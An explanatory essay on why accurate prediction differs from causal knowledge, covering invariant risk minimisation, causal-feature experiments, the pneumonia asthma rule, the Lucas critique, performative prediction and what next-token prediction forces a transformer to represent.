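An image is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel causes anything worth predicting, so testing sets of pixels would be pointless. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and three colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation*, which looks for an invariant way of describing the image. A network φ turns the image into a short description, and a classifier w makes a prediction from it. Writing Rₑ for the average error in environment e, the method is to

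minimise the sum of Rₑ(w ∘ φ) over the training environments,
on condition that w is the best possible classifier for φ in each of them.

If the description includes a cue that is more reliable in one environment than another, the best classifier for the first environment gives that cue more weight. No single classifier is then best in every environment, so the condition rules out such a description.

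Their demonstration used images of handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into low and high. The researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong at random, so shape could predict at most 75% of the labels. They then coloured the images so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in another, but only 10% in the test. A network trained in the ordinary way, by minimising its average error on all the training images, relied on colour and got 17% of the test images right. A network trained with invariant risk minimisation got 67% right.

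Solving the problem exactly is very hard, so practical versions replace the condition with a penalty that is easier to calculate. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that this penalty can miss the right invariance even in simple problems much like the one with coloured digits, and can do worse than ordinary training. They also found it extremely sensitive to which examples happen to be in the data. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) explains that the penalty allows predictors that break the original condition, and that training with it favours them whenever they have a lower training error.

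*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that, under mild assumptions, a solution that uses only unreliable cues has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor. It also shows that some classifiers come extremely close to satisfying the method's requirements but still depend on unreliable cues for most images and do worse than chance when conditions change enough.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), two of the method's inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, compared it with ordinary training and with other methods designed for new environments, on several collections of images. No method was consistently better than ordinary training. The coloured digits show that invariance can help a great deal when the misleading cue reverses direction. The later comparisons suggest that such reversals are rare in the collections researchers use,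 or that the methods don't find the invariance when it matters.

### A test on sixteen tasks

These results could reflect a problem with the algorithms or with the idea behind them. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea more directly by choosing the causal features themselves. Their 16 prediction tasks covered health, work, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had data from different groups or places, called domains, so they could train a model in some domains and test it in others.

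For each task, they read the research literature and sorted the available features. They labelled a feature *causal* only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome can hardly affect it. A wider set of *arguably causal* features added those that could plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome might also affect them. For diabetes, for example, they classed education, sex, marital status and past smoking as causal. They classed obesity as only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can make people gain weight, and high blood pressure and strokes as effects of the disease. The table shows how many features each set had in five of the tasks.

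| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | 28 | 25 | 12 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

They trained about 42,000 models of many types. In all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, models with all the features were the most accurate in both the familiar domains and the new ones, and models with only the causal features were the least accurate. In seven tasks, the models with all the features also lost significantly less accuracy in the move to a new domain than the causal models did. The causal models lost less in only one task, predicting death in hospital, where they predicted the more common outcome for everybody.

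In all five tasks where the data included clear effects of the outcome, adding even these to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. Algorithms designed to find invariant relations, such as invariant risk minimisation, never outperformed an ordinary model given the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt also ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it identified causes in only one.

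To account for possible mistakes in their labels, they dropped causal features one at a time, added single features to the wider set, and tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Almost nothing beat using all the features. The exception was a task about whether students would answer a question correctly, where removing the skill being tested improved predictions in new domains. That skill is surely a cause of whether students get the answer right, so the exception doesn't support the case for causal features.

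*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on eight of the tasks. The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions in new domains.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |

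Every method here did worst with the strict causal features. But the decision trees did only very slightly better with all features than with the arguably causal ones, and the neural network did slightly worse. So these results are strong evidence against using only the few features that are certain to be causes, but much weaker evidence against leaving out features that have no plausible effect on the outcome.

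### Why the causal features lost

The theorem about adversaries limits how badly a forecaster can do in the worst possible conditions. No adversary chose the new domains in these tasks, so the theorem can be true without applying to them. In the viral infection example, the test result predicted much better than exposure to the virus, with a score of 0.018 against 0.050. If the tests became less accurate but the forecasters kept announcing their old probabilities, the share of uninfected people who test positive would have to rise from 2% to about 7.7% before the forecaster who uses exposure won. Smaller changes would reduce the test's lead without reversing it. Nastl and Hardt reached the same conclusion from their own simulations, in which causal features predicted best only after a strong shift.

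The theorem also assumes that the features include all the direct causes. Five facts about a hospital patient leave out many of those causes, even if each fact is certain to matter. The missing causes may differ between domains, and other features, such as symptoms, can help simply by carrying information about them.

The new domains may also contain much the same kinds of people in different proportions, which Nastl and Hardt suggest as one explanation of their results. If two states differ only in their share of retired people, and retired people with the same characteristics have the same chance of an outcome in both, the best prediction for each person is the same in either state. Ordinary models with enough data then come close to that prediction, and removing features can only make them worse.

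Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the comparison hadn't really tested the causal theory. They looked at three tasks with especially large gaps between predictors using causal features and those using all features. Many of the features whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains had been labelled causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race in predicting income. For many non-causal features, that relation hardly changed. Causal mechanisms are supposed to remain stable, so the team concluded that either the labels were wrong or there were unrecorded common causes.

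They may well be right, but that doesn't much help someone choosing features for a real forecast. Nastl and Hardt consulted the research on each task, and also a medical practitioner for the hospital data. If careful people can't tell in advance which features have a stable relation to the outcome, the advice to use causal features is hard to follow. It is more practical to measure stability across domains and keep the stable features, but doing so doesn't require knowing what causes what.

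Machlanski and colleagues also constructed a case in which causal features win. They generated outcomes from the equation

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features and s is the strength of their link to the outcome. They trained models with s = 1. When s was still 1 in the test, the model with all the features did better. When they changed s to −1, the model with only x did better. They didn't report values in between, but the equation implies what would happen. If x and r are independent and have an average of zero, the extra squared error is proportional to (1 − s)² for the model with all features and to s² for the model with only x. The causal model therefore wins only when s is below one half, so the other features must lose more than half their strength before ignoring them pays. The barometer that sometimes reads at random has the same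 threshold.

Social scientists may not be surprised by this. Nastl and Hardt point out that smaller classes seem to have improved learning much more in Tennessee than in California, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright has long argued that causal regularities hold in narrower circumstances than people think. These differences match the last row of the barometer table, where the effect of low pressure itself changes, so even a prediction based on the cause can fail.

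### Unrecorded causes and a few new cases

Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the problem to unrecorded common causes. For example, a state's economic policy may affect both a household's income and whether it receives food stamps. If the policy differs between states, so will the relation between income and food stamps, even if income has the same direct effect in each. In their artificial data, the outcome rises with a feature within every domain, but falls with it when one line is fitted to all the domains together. Adding another feature that the unrecorded cause also affects makes the model's predictions more accurate, even though this feature has no effect on the outcome.

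It is less certain that this explains the 16 tasks. They infer hidden common causes because several kinds of shift occur together in the real data, but this could have other explanations. They asked a language model, GPT-4o, to suggest what the causes might be. Their estimates of the change in the relation between features and outcome are also hard to accept. For seven of the eight tasks the estimate is about 2, but this quantity can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome. The artificial example does show that their explanation could work, and that a feature with no causal role can make a model more robust.

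Forecasters often have a little information about the new conditions, such as the outcomes of the first few dozen patients at a new hospital. Kostin and colleagues ask what causal knowledge adds in that situation. In their example, a model trained on one population has to predict skin cancer in another with different skin tones. The link between cancer and one symptom has changed, and the link to a second symptom may have changed too. Using only the causes of cancer is safe, but adding the second symptom improves the predictions if its link has held.

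Their solution is to train a model for each possibility on the old data and use the new cases to choose between them. They prove that this works for linear models if the candidates differ enough in accuracy under the new conditions. The number of new cases needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in average squared error between the best candidate and the others, so halving the difference doubles the number. With fewer cases, no method can reliably choose the better model. Large shifts tend to make the differences large, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions have changed a lot. When conditions have changed only a little, the candidates perform almost equally well, and choosing the wrong one adds little error.

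## When a prediction is used to choose an action

People usually want a forecast because they have to decide what to do. An accurate forecast is enough for some decisions. Others depend on what the action would change, and for those, a forecaster with an excellent score can give disastrous advice.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with two decisions about rain. Deciding whether to take an umbrella to work on a cloudy day depends only on how likely rain is, while deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought depends on whether dancing makes rain more likely.

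Write X₀ for the action, Y for the outcome and π for the payoff, which depends on both. A little more of the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is what the action is worth for a given outcome, Y. An umbrella is worth a lot in a storm and nothing in sunshine, so calculating this term requires predicting Y. The second term contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the action's effect on the outcome, which is a causal fact. Umbrellas don't affect rain, so their second term is zero. A rain dance doesn't keep anyone dry, so its first term is zero except for the dancers' fee, which can be known without a forecast.

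A cue can be nearly as useful as a cause for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose that carrying an umbrella loses 2 points a day and getting caught in a storm without one loses 10. Carrying one is then better whenever the chance of a storm is above 0.2. In the barometer example, someone who knows only the base rate of 0.31 always carries an umbrella and loses 2 points a day. Someone who carries it only after a low reading loses 1.43 on average, and someone who goes by the air pressure loses 1.30. Using the barometer therefore achieves 82% of the reduction in loss that comes from using the air pressure.

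Holding up the mercury in a barometer would not keep storms away, because forcing the reading leaves the chance of a storm at 0.31.

Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement. The operation costs about $15,000 and takes months to recover from, so it is futile for a patient who will soon die of something else. The researchers studied 98,090 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, who had the operation in 2010. They fitted a model to two thirds of these patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. The rate was 24.2% among the 10% of patients whom the model ranked as riskiest. Among the riskiest 1%, it was 43.5% according to the paper's table, but 56% according to its text.

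In their simulation, reassigning operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to eligible patients at lower risk would avert 10,512 futile operations a year across Medicare. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, so whether the policy is good depends on how much the delay would hurt them.

Treating this as a pure prediction problem took some causal knowledge. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused them. They also considered whether the riskiest patients had the most to gain from surgery, and found that signs of need, such as doctor visits for joint pain, didn't vary significantly with risk. Likewise, we can ignore causes when deciding whether to take an umbrella only because we already know that umbrellas don't affect the weather.

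### The asthma rule

In the 1990s, a project in the United States tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Among the roughly 30% of patients each method rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

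One method learned rules of the form "if the patient has these features, predict low risk". *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports that the project's doctors wanted the death rate among patients labelled low-risk to be no more than about 1%. One set of rules met that standard while labelling 35% of the test patients as low-risk.

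*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how a rule learner, trained on one of the project's datasets, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. According to the paper, hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. The rule was correct under existing care, but using it to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous, because the asthmatic patients' low death rate depended on hospital treatment.

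The patients with the lowest predicted risk can be the ones most harmed by being sent home. Take an invented example in which 5% of asthmatic patients die if treated in hospital and 20% die if sent home, while for everyone else the figures are 11% and 13%. A doctor who goes by predicted risk will send the asthmatic patients home first. But going home raises their risk by 15 percentage points and everyone else's by only 2.

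This breaks an assumption that both of the 1990s papers stated. The data covered only people in hospital, so the researchers had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying there would also have a very low risk at home. Cooper and colleagues said that doctors would eventually have to test any such model in practice.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. Logistic regression had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but they could see and change its weight on asthma. They could have removed asthma from the neural network as well, but they didn't know what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get more intensive care and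 so appear to be at low risk.

The evidence for this story is good but incomplete. The two 1990s papers list asthma as a variable and don't mention the rule. But when Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer model to the same 14,199 patients, it also gave asthmatic patients a lower risk, along with patients who had chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. None of the 46 features records what treatment a patient received, so the data can't confirm that intensive care was the reason. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The model's score is the same for either reason, but the difference matters for the decision, because a patient who does well thanks to coming early might also do well at home, while one who does well thanks to intensive care would not.

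The original model was still suitable for some purposes. Caruana (2022) says a pneumonia model with the same asthma pattern is good for health insurers, who need to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get. The model needs to be repaired only before someone uses it to change that care.

### Relations that policy breaks

The link between asthma and survival depended on doctors continuing to act as they had. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of the equations governments used to plan economic policy. People's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so an equation fitted under one policy may fail under another. One of his examples was the relation between inflation and unemployment.

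Imagine an economy in which firms hire more people when prices rise faster than anyone expected. In percentages,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

For years inflation varies unpredictably around 2%, and everyone expects 2%. An economist fits a line to the records and gets unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation, which predicts well. The government concludes that inflation of 6% will bring unemployment down to 3%, and adopts 6% inflation as a permanent policy.

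| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment the fitted line predicts | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average year before the policy | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| First year of the policy | 6% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Once people expect the policy | 6% | 6% | 3% | 5% |

The policy works for a year and then leaves the country with higher inflation and the same unemployment as before. Surprise inflation does reduce unemployment in this economy, but the fitted line was accurate only while people expected 2% inflation, and the policy changed that expectation. Someone who knew the original equation and how people form expectations could have predicted all three rows.

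Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. The example shows that a relation can fail when policy changes, but it is less clear how often this matters in practice. Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature in 1995 and found almost no studies that demonstrated the problem in real data.

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when the authorities use them for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually quote a later version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, if a bank prefers applicants with few open credit lines, applicants can close some of theirs before applying, which makes them look safer without making them more likely to repay.

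Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues simulate such applicants in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Applicants weigh the benefit of looking safer against the difficulty of changing a feature, so they change it in proportion to the weight the bank gives it. Because they all change it by the same amount, the bank can correct for this by refitting its model. If some applicants could change the feature more easily than others, it would also be less informative about who will repay. A feature that applicants can improve only by becoming better able to repay would not have this problem.

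### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts also affect traffic. The forecaster causes these distribution shifts, unlike the shifts between hospitals.

The first example can be told as a story about loans. Half of a bank's applicants are risky and half are safe. If the bank forecast a 50% chance of default for everyone, 70% of the risky applicants and 30% of the safe ones would default. Every 10 percentage points the bank adds to its forecast for risky applicants raises their interest rate enough to add 2 points to their default rate. Every 10 points it subtracts from its forecast for safe applicants lowers their interest rate enough to take 2 points off their default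 rate.

After a year of forecasting 0.5, the bank sees that 70% of its risky applicants defaulted and refits its model to forecast 0.70. Now 74% default, so it forecasts 0.74, and then 74.8% default. The forecasts settle at 0.75, where 75% default and refitting no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*.

| Forecast for risky applicants | Share who default | Expected Brier score |
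|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.250 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| 0.75 (stable) | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 0.83 (best score) | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is accurate, but the bank can get a better score by exaggerating, because a more extreme forecast produces more extreme outcomes, which are easier to predict. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but here it does. The best-scoring forecast also gives risky applicants the highest default rate in the table.

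Refitting doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The *curvature* γ measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The *smoothness* β limits how quickly the slope of the error changes when the parameters or the data change. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks toward zero if εβ/γ is below 1. In the loan example, each refit multiplies the distance by 0.2, so the forecasts of 0.70, 0.74 and 0.748 are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002 away from the stable forecast of 0.75. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that refitting is not guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's conditions fails.

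Another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples works like a traffic forecast that every driver acts on. If the forecast chance of a jam is at least 0.5, everyone avoids the road and there is no jam. If it is lower, everyone takes the road and it jams. Refitting the forecast after each day makes it alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and it is wrong every day. Always forecasting 0.5 gives the best score.

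A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing between forecasts at random. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a proof by Farina and Perdomo that a suitable random mixture of models is always close to stable, however the data respond to the models. In the traffic example, a forecaster who tosses a coin each day to choose between 0.49 and 0.51 will see jams on half of the days, and no single forecast would fit those days noticeably better. These forecasts don't help drivers, because a jam follows every forecast of 0.49 and never follows a forecast of 0.51.

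Stable models are often nearly as good as the best ones. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, if the error doesn't change too sharply when the data change, the distance between a stable model and the best one is at most proportional to the sensitivity. But a stable model can be much worse than the best one when the sensitivity is high. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model has the worst score of all. When the sensitivity is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, refitting is guaranteed to converge to that model.

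### Medical forecasts that fulfil themselves

If a bank's forecast causes a default, the default makes the forecast look better. In 2025 Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that the same can happen in medicine. A model can harm patients when doctors use it and still distinguish well between those who will die and those who will survive, because the harm makes its forecasts come true.

In an invented example, half of a hospital's cancer patients have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones. All of them get radiotherapy, and 60% of the fast-growing group and 30% of the slow-growing group die within a year. A model learns to forecast these death rates. Doctors then stop giving radiotherapy to patients with a poor forecast, to spare them the burden of treatment. But radiotherapy was helping those patients, and without it 90% of them die.

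| What doctors do | Deaths, fast-growing tumours | Deaths, all patients | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone as before | 60% | 45% | 0.65 | 0.225 |
| Stop treating fast-growing tumours | 90% | 60% | 0.81 | 0.195 |
| The same, after refitting the model | 90% | 60% | 0.81 | 0.150 |
| Treat fast-growing tumours more intensively | 40% | 35% | 0.55 | 0.245 |

Using the model to withhold treatment kills another 15 patients in every hundred and improves both scores. In the last row, doctors respond to the same forecasts by giving these patients more treatment, which saves 10 in every hundred but worsens both scores. A hospital that chose between these uses by the model's scores after deployment would therefore withhold treatment.

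Comparing the forecasts with the actual death rates can reveal a problem. Before refitting, the model forecasts a death rate of 60% for fast-growing tumours, but 90% of these patients die. After refitting, the forecasts are accurate again, so the comparison no longer reveals the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's forecasts match the observed frequencies both before and after deployment, then using it hasn't changed the outcomes, so it was no use for deciding on treatment. A helpful model's forecasts should therefore match the frequencies less closely after deployment, at least until someone refits it.

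These results show that such models can exist, but they don't show how common they are. Testing whether a particular model helps requires comparing patients whose doctors use it with patients whose doctors don't. Cooper and colleagues suggested a trial of this kind for pneumonia, in which half of the doctors, chosen at random, would have access to the model.

### Learning effects from past actions

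A predictor might still learn what actions do through ordinary prediction, if it had good records of past actions and their results. Suppose the weather records show on which days someone pushed down the barometer's mercury, and that a coin toss decided the days. Storms came on 31% of those days, so a forecaster who fits the records will learn to ignore the low readings on them. The scoring rule is the same as before, but the records now contain interventions, and predicting what follows them requires knowing their effects.

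The coin toss is essential. If a prankster had pushed down the mercury only when the air pressure wasn't low, storms would have come on 10% of those days. The same forecaster would then conclude that pushing down the mercury prevents storms.

When nobody has randomised the actions, the forecaster needs records that include whatever influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, and that contain examples of each action for each type of case. The pneumonia records included no patients treated at home, so the death rate of asthmatic patients at home could not be calculated from them. Estimating it would have required a further assumption, even with a larger network or more records from the same hospitals.

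Cooper and colleagues thought the ideal data would come from a trial that sent patients home or to hospital at random, but this would be unethical because it would send some severely ill people home. A more realistic option was to use another study's records of patients treated at home and patients treated in hospital, and predict each patient's outcome separately for the two settings. Unrecorded influences could still bias these predictions. Doctors send home the patients who look well, so if the records leave out what the doctors noticed, home will seem safer than it is.

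The essay *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* cites a 1987 comparison by Fraker and Maynard of estimates from ordinary statistical methods with the results of randomised trials of government job programmes. For one programme, none of the 12 estimates was reasonably close to the effect in the trial, and for another, 4 of 12 were. The essay argues that even the best non-experimental research barely beats a coin toss at predicting the results of randomised trials. A few job programmes are thin evidence for such a broad claim, and the essay itself says that collections of such comparisons are rare.

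A forecaster whose predictions affect the outcome runs a kind of experiment with every new model. Perdomo and colleagues point out that changing a deployed model's parameters is an intervention, and the data that follow show its effect. The bank saw 70% of its risky applicants default when it forecast 0.50, and 74% when it forecast 0.70. If the default rate rises linearly with the forecast and nothing else changed between the two years, the bank can calculate from these figures that a forecast of 0.83 would score best, which it would never discover by refitting alone. But if a recession had raised the second figure from 74% to 76%, the bank would overestimate the effect of its forecasts by half and calculate that its best forecast for every risky applicant was certain default.

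## What predicting a sequence forces a predictor to track

A forecaster who predicts one kind of event can often rely on one good cue. Predicting a sequence is more demanding, because a fact that doesn't help with the next item may help with a later one. Developers first train a language model on this kind of task. The model reads a text and, at every point, gives probabilities for the next *token*, a word or part of a word.

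In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. Patel had asked whether a network trained to predict human writing could ever surpass humans. Sutskever replied that what people write comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that a network could deduce all of these from next-token prediction. He said it might then extrapolate to how a person far more capable than anyone alive would behave.

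### The last page of a detective novel

Sutskever gave his best-known argument in the same month, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. His example was a complicated detective novel, read up to the last page, where the detective is about to name the culprit. He argued that a network's understanding of the text keeps increasing as it gets better at predicting words like that name (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes him as saying the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

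Sutskever also had some evidence from a small network that OpenAI had trained years earlier to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The researchers found a single unit in it that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Sutskever added that networks trained only on text represent red as more similar to orange than to blue.

A reader who can always name the murderer from the clues has surely understood the plot. The argument also needs the claim that nobody can predict well without understanding, and whether that holds depends partly on how predictions are scored. Developers usually score a language model by its loss in bits, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, and the rule is strictly proper, like the Brier score.

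Suppose the novel has six suspects. A reader with no information gives each a probability of 1/6, for a loss of 2.58 bits. Another reader ignores the clues but knows that the culprit in such novels is often the least suspicious character. If this cue is right half the time, the reader can give that character 1/2 and the others 1/10 each, for an average loss of 2.16 bits. A reader who has solved the case has a loss of zero, but in a novel of 80,000 words, the 2.16-bit improvement over the cue is only about 0.00003 bits per word. Understanding the plot also helps to predict other words, so the real advantage is larger. Still, a network could have a very good average score without being able to identify the culprit.

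### Predicting can be harder than writing

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument a few weeks later in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He pointed out that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it. He was answering people who thought that a network trained on human text could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it.

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. The writer of a line can choose 53 and 71, multiply them and put 3,763 first. Someone predicting the line sees 3,763 and has to factorise it to know that 53 comes next. Once 53 appears, a simple division gives 71. Multiplication remains easy when the primes have hundreds of digits, but factorising their product is far beyond ordinary computers.

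Other texts can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists can write the results section of a paper by reporting what their experiment showed, while a predictor has to anticipate the results. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires knowing that person well. A writer may spend hours on a passage that a network has to predict in a fixed number of steps per token.

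Yudkowsky concluded that the difficulty of the training task doesn't stop at human intelligence. He also called it a "naked mathematical truth" that this task is harder than being a human. Commenters objected that being a human has no upper limit of difficulty either, so the comparison means little unless someone specifies how well each task has to be done. Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading, that the training rewards some abilities beyond the human level.

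Another comment on the post, more important for Sutskever's claim, is that you can't tell much about how well a particular network will score from what the scoring rule would reward in the limit. A network that can't factorise large numbers can still predict how long the first prime will be and that it will end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. It will use those cues and lose score on the digits it can't work out.

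### Pasts that lead to the same futures

A theory called computational mechanics makes part of Sutskever's claim precise. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced its central idea in 1989, and Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield proved the main theorems in 2001. They treat two pasts as equivalent if

P(future | first past) = P(future | second past) for every possible future.

This sorts all pasts into classes called *causal states*. Someone who knows which class the past belongs to can forget everything else about the past and predict just as well.

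An optimal predictor also can't merge two classes. Suppose a forecaster keeps notes instead of the whole past and updates them after each new symbol. If two pasts from different classes lead to the same notes, the same new symbols will produce the same predictions in both cases. But the two futures differ in their probabilities, so after some run of symbols the correct probabilities for the next symbol will differ too, and the forecaster will be wrong in at least one case. Predicting one symbol at a time can therefore require information about the distant future.

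The *even process* is a standard example. It is a random string of 0s and 1s in which every run of 1s between two 0s has an even length. One can produce it by repeatedly tossing a coin and writing 0 for heads and 11 for tails, which might give

0 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 0.

Once a 0 has appeared, the process has two causal states. If the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the number is odd, the next symbol must be 1. The forecaster has to track this parity because the last symbol alone is not enough to determine it.

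| What the forecaster uses | Average cost per symbol |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.918 bits |
| The last symbol | 0.874 bits |
| The last 4 symbols | 0.730 bits |
| The last 10 symbols | 0.675 bits |
| The parity | 0.667 bits |

Two thirds of the symbols are 1s, and a forecaster who always announces that frequency has an average loss of 0.918 bits per symbol. A forecaster who sees only the last symbol loses 1 bit after a 0, when the next symbol depends on a coin toss. After a 1, this forecaster can't tell whether it was the first or second of a pair. The next symbol is then 1 with probability 3/4, for an average loss of 0.811 bits, so the overall average is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.811 = 0.874 bits. A forecaster who tracks whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd loses 1 bit when it is even, which is two thirds of the time, and nothing when it is odd, for an average of 0.667 bits.

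### What the theory does not require

The theorem applies only to optimal predictors, and a predictor can be very close to optimal and still fail whenever a rare distinction matters. For example, a forecaster that sees only the last ten symbols gets 97% of the improvement that tracking the parity would give, because those symbols reveal the parity unless all of them are 1s, which happens one time in 32. But after a 0 and eleven 1s, another 1 is certain, and this forecaster gives it a probability of only 0.667.

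The name "causal state" is also misleading, because a causal state is a class of pasts, and different mechanisms can produce the same classes. For example, two machines can print the even process on a paper tape in different ways. The first tosses a coin and prints 0 for heads and 11 for tails. The second reads back along the tape and prints 1 if the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 1. Their outputs have the same probabilities. But if somebody changes the first 1 of a pair to a 0 before the next symbol is printed, the first machine still prints its second 1, while the second reads a 0, tosses a coin and prints a 1 only half the time.

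Optimal prediction of a sequence requires tracking everything in its past that bears on its future, which can be a great deal. It doesn't require knowing what would happen if someone interfered. A perfect forecaster of the untouched tape cannot tell which machine is printing it, just as opposite causal accounts of pressure and storms received identical scores.

The theory also ignores how much computation a prediction takes. In Yudkowsky's list, the product determines both primes, so an optimal predictor would give them a probability of 1, whether or not anything could factor the product in time.

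### Beliefs about a hidden state

The forecaster in these examples sees only the symbols and has to infer the hidden state that produces them. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) call Sutskever's intuition natural but not formal, and use computational mechanics to derive a testable prediction from it. They trained small networks on sequences from processes they designed, so they knew which hidden states produced each sequence.

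A *belief state* is a probability for each hidden state, given the symbols so far. The word "belief" here means only these probabilities. After each new symbol x, the correct update is

new belief in state j ∝ the sum, over each state i, of (old belief in i) × P(print x and move to j | i),

with the results scaled so that they add up to 1. In the even process, the parity is even with probability 2/3 before any symbols appear. A 1 then brings this down to 1/2, a second 1 brings it back to 2/3, and the first 0 settles the parity for good.

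In other processes, the forecaster never becomes certain of the hidden state. Shai and colleagues' main example, called Mess3, has three hidden states and prints the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the others, and it prints the letter that matches its new state 85% of the time. Each letter is imperfect evidence of the state, so the forecaster's probabilities keep changing and can take infinitely many values. The belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle with one corner for each hidden state.

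A mechanism with three states can therefore require a predictor with infinitely many states. This result is a provable version of Yudkowsky's point, although it concerns how many states a predictor must distinguish, not how hard its calculations are.

Shai and colleagues trained a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next letter in a sequence. At each position, a transformer holds a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which each layer adds to. Their network had four layers, 64 numbers at each position and a context of ten letters. They recorded this list, a, for many sequences, calculated the correct belief state b for each, and used linear regression to find the W and c that make Wa + c as close as possible to b.

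The regression recovered the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, all the points collapsed into the middle of the triangle. This showed that the regression could not produce the fractal from just any set of numbers.

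In Mess3, the belief state and the probabilities of the next letter are linearly equivalent, so a network that represented only those probabilities would produce the same fractal. A process called RRXOR is a better test. It prints two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor that forgets it can't predict the third.

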